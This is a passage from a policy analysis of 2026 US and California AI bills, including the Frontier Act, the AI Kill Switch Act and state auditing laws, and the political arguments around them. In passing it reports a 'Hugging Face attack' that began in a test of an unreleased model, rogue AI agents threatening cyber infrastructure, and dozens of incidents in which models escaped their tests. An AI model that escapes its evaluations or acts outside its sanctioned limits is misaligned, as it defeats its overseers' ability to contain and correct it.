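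On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied the next day that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation and should "not smother American innovation".

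President Trump went further on 14 September, calling the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He said President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and he described AI and data centres as the greatest engine of economic development in history. Trump was using the familiar arguments about China and growth against safety rules, and he treated the company heads' support for regulation as a reason for suspicion.

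The next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a narrower appeal, asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. They could argue from an event that nobody disputed. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what rogue agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure. But the House had only that week left before a recess lasting until after the midterm elections, and Johnson had already signalled that it would not act.

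### The two House bills

The Frontier Act would require large developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes well beyond the Illinois law, whose auditors can only report what they find.

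Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI. He made one safety argument and two economic ones in a single sentence, for a bill that would give government more power than SB 53 gives California. A cosponsor could have joined for any of the three reasons, so even if the bill passed, we couldn't tell which argument had worked.

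Lieu and Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act mainly as protection against catastrophic harm. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require that companies keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue in fines after 25 days, so it couldn't treat them as a minor cost of doing business.

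However, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran would need to change both conditions if they want the bill to prevent another attack like the one that drew attention to it.

The revenue test could leave another gap. The law applies only to operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has no such revenue, so a company's most capable model could stay outside the law for months unless the law treated it as a new version of an older system.

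### California returns to the kill switch

By September 2026, Newsom was reconsidering an idea he had vetoed. On September 9, he signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. The legislature had already passed them, so Coxon's resignation that week can't explain their passage.

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register and meet standards of independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved auditors. It also gives companies a reason to hire an auditor, because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from a model. An earlier version of SB 813 would also have set up a state commission on AI standards, according to an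 analysis for the California State Assembly.

The sponsors made different safety arguments. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that "real threats to humanity" had come to light that week (his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, spoke of communities and critical infrastructure, and said that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that California was adding to a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI supported both bills.

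Nine days later, Newsom ordered his officials to put the two laws into effect sooner and asked experts how to strengthen them. In his announcement, which Random Lengths News reproduced in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. California's law had the same kind of gap as Lieu's bill, and Newsom asked whether the state should expand its definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like the attack.

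In their 18 November report, the experts recommended mandatory independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. They also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design its successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health.

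Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, then promoted a stronger version of the idea two years later. He had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and dozens of incidents in which models escaped their tests provided it. This is probably the clearest case of incidents changing what an official was willing to support.

But his political position had changed too. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and he contrasted his plan with Trump's inaction. He is also about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to sign or veto any bill that follows. Recommending a law is less politically risky for a governor than signing one. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", which is a better sign than Newsom's recommendation that the proposals will keep their support after Newsom leaves.

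### Amodei's plan and "regulatory capture"

In November, Amodei described the legislation he wanted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposed a general pause.

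Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend rules to serve themselves instead of the public. The suspicion has some basis, because making every developer wait 60 to 90 days may help whoever is ahead when the wait begins to stay ahead. But a company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to ask that the government be able to block its training.

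Officials can judge the charge of capture better by looking at a bill's details, such as who chooses the auditor, than by guessing at Amodei's motives. A staff member at METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. Newsom's experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. An advocate who mentions Anthropic's support for a bill can answer the charge by pointing to a provision, such as state assignment of auditors, that limits a developer's control over who checks its work.

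### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

| Measure | What its backers appealed to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 286 | Safety, transparency and consumer protection | Died in the state Senate; Fiefia plans to bring it back |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Threats to humanity, communities and critical infrastructure | Law; officials are preparing to register and approve auditors |
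| California's shutdown power and mandatory testing | Prevention of catastrophe while Washington does nothing | Recommendations only; legislators can propose bills from 7 December |
| Frontier Act | Catastrophic risk, clear rules and American leadership | Trahan is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law, but Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wanted a vote on his bill before the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

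The election had mixed effects for the Frontier Act's supporters. Trahan's new version would set a national minimum, let states set stricter rules, and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trahan can probably pass the bill in the next House without him, because Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, that still requires 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A stronger text might therefore please safety advocates but lose votes it needs to become law.

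In November, Republicans and Democrats launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Its name combines two of the outcomes that advocates appeal to, much as Obernolte did.

### How far each factor explains the outcomes

In the states, changes to a bill's text are the best-supported explanation for why it moved forward. SB 53 passed after Wiener dropped the most demanding parts of SB 1047, and the RAISE Act also became less demanding. Utah is an important exception: a bill much like SB 53 failed there when the White House objected. Making a bill less demanding seems to help when someone who can block it has a specific objection, but not much when that person opposes any state law.

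Incidents brought existing proposals forward and seem to have helped change Newsom's mind, but they weren't enough to get a bill through Congress. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons doesn't face the same obstacles. British ministers knew about the same attacks and warnings, yet they rejected a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026 and still hadn't passed the AI rules Labour had promised before the 2024 election. So deadlock in Washington can't be the only reason warnings don't lead to laws. Incidents aren't necessary either, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, both well before the Hugging Face attack.

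The source of a warning may matter, but the evidence is mixed. Coxon gave up his job to speak, and Republican senators reportedly took notice. Four of the most powerful people in the industry then supported a slowdown, and President Trump used their support against them. This may be because someone who resigns has to give something up, while a chief executive might profit from new rules. However, Trump had political and economic reasons to reject regulation whoever asked for it, and he might have dismissed Coxon just as quickly.

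The effect of framing is the hardest to judge, because the framing usually changed along with the bill's text. Two other bills suggest that what a rule requires can matter more. Johnson, who opposed burdensome AI rules, supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill after a suspected Chinese espionage case involving Nvidia's chief executive. Those limits restrict sales to China, while frontier safety rules apply to what American developers do at home. A national security argument can therefore persuade a politician to support one rule but not another.

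On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the other bill, which would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The benefit to voters is direct, so the vote fits the idea that direct links persuade more easily. But the bill would also change federal permitting, and some senators may have voted for it because it would make construction easier.

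These cases can't show how much any one factor would have achieved by itself. There are only a handful, and most drew coverage because something dramatic had happened or the bill had advanced unusually far. Bills that died in committee without attracting attention would be just as useful for learning which arguments fail, but few reporters cover them. Sponsors' public statements are also incomplete evidence of what they told colleagues in private.

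Utah may soon provide a better comparison. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia told a panel on 1 December he would bring his proposal back in the coming session. If he keeps the text the same and the White House objects again, the main differences will be the year's incidents, the election and his own move to the Senate. A second defeat would suggest that these changes can't overcome the president's opposition in a Republican state. If the bill passes, the attacks will be one possible reason, but others will be Fiefia's own vote and Republican senators' knowledge that he unseated one of their colleagues.
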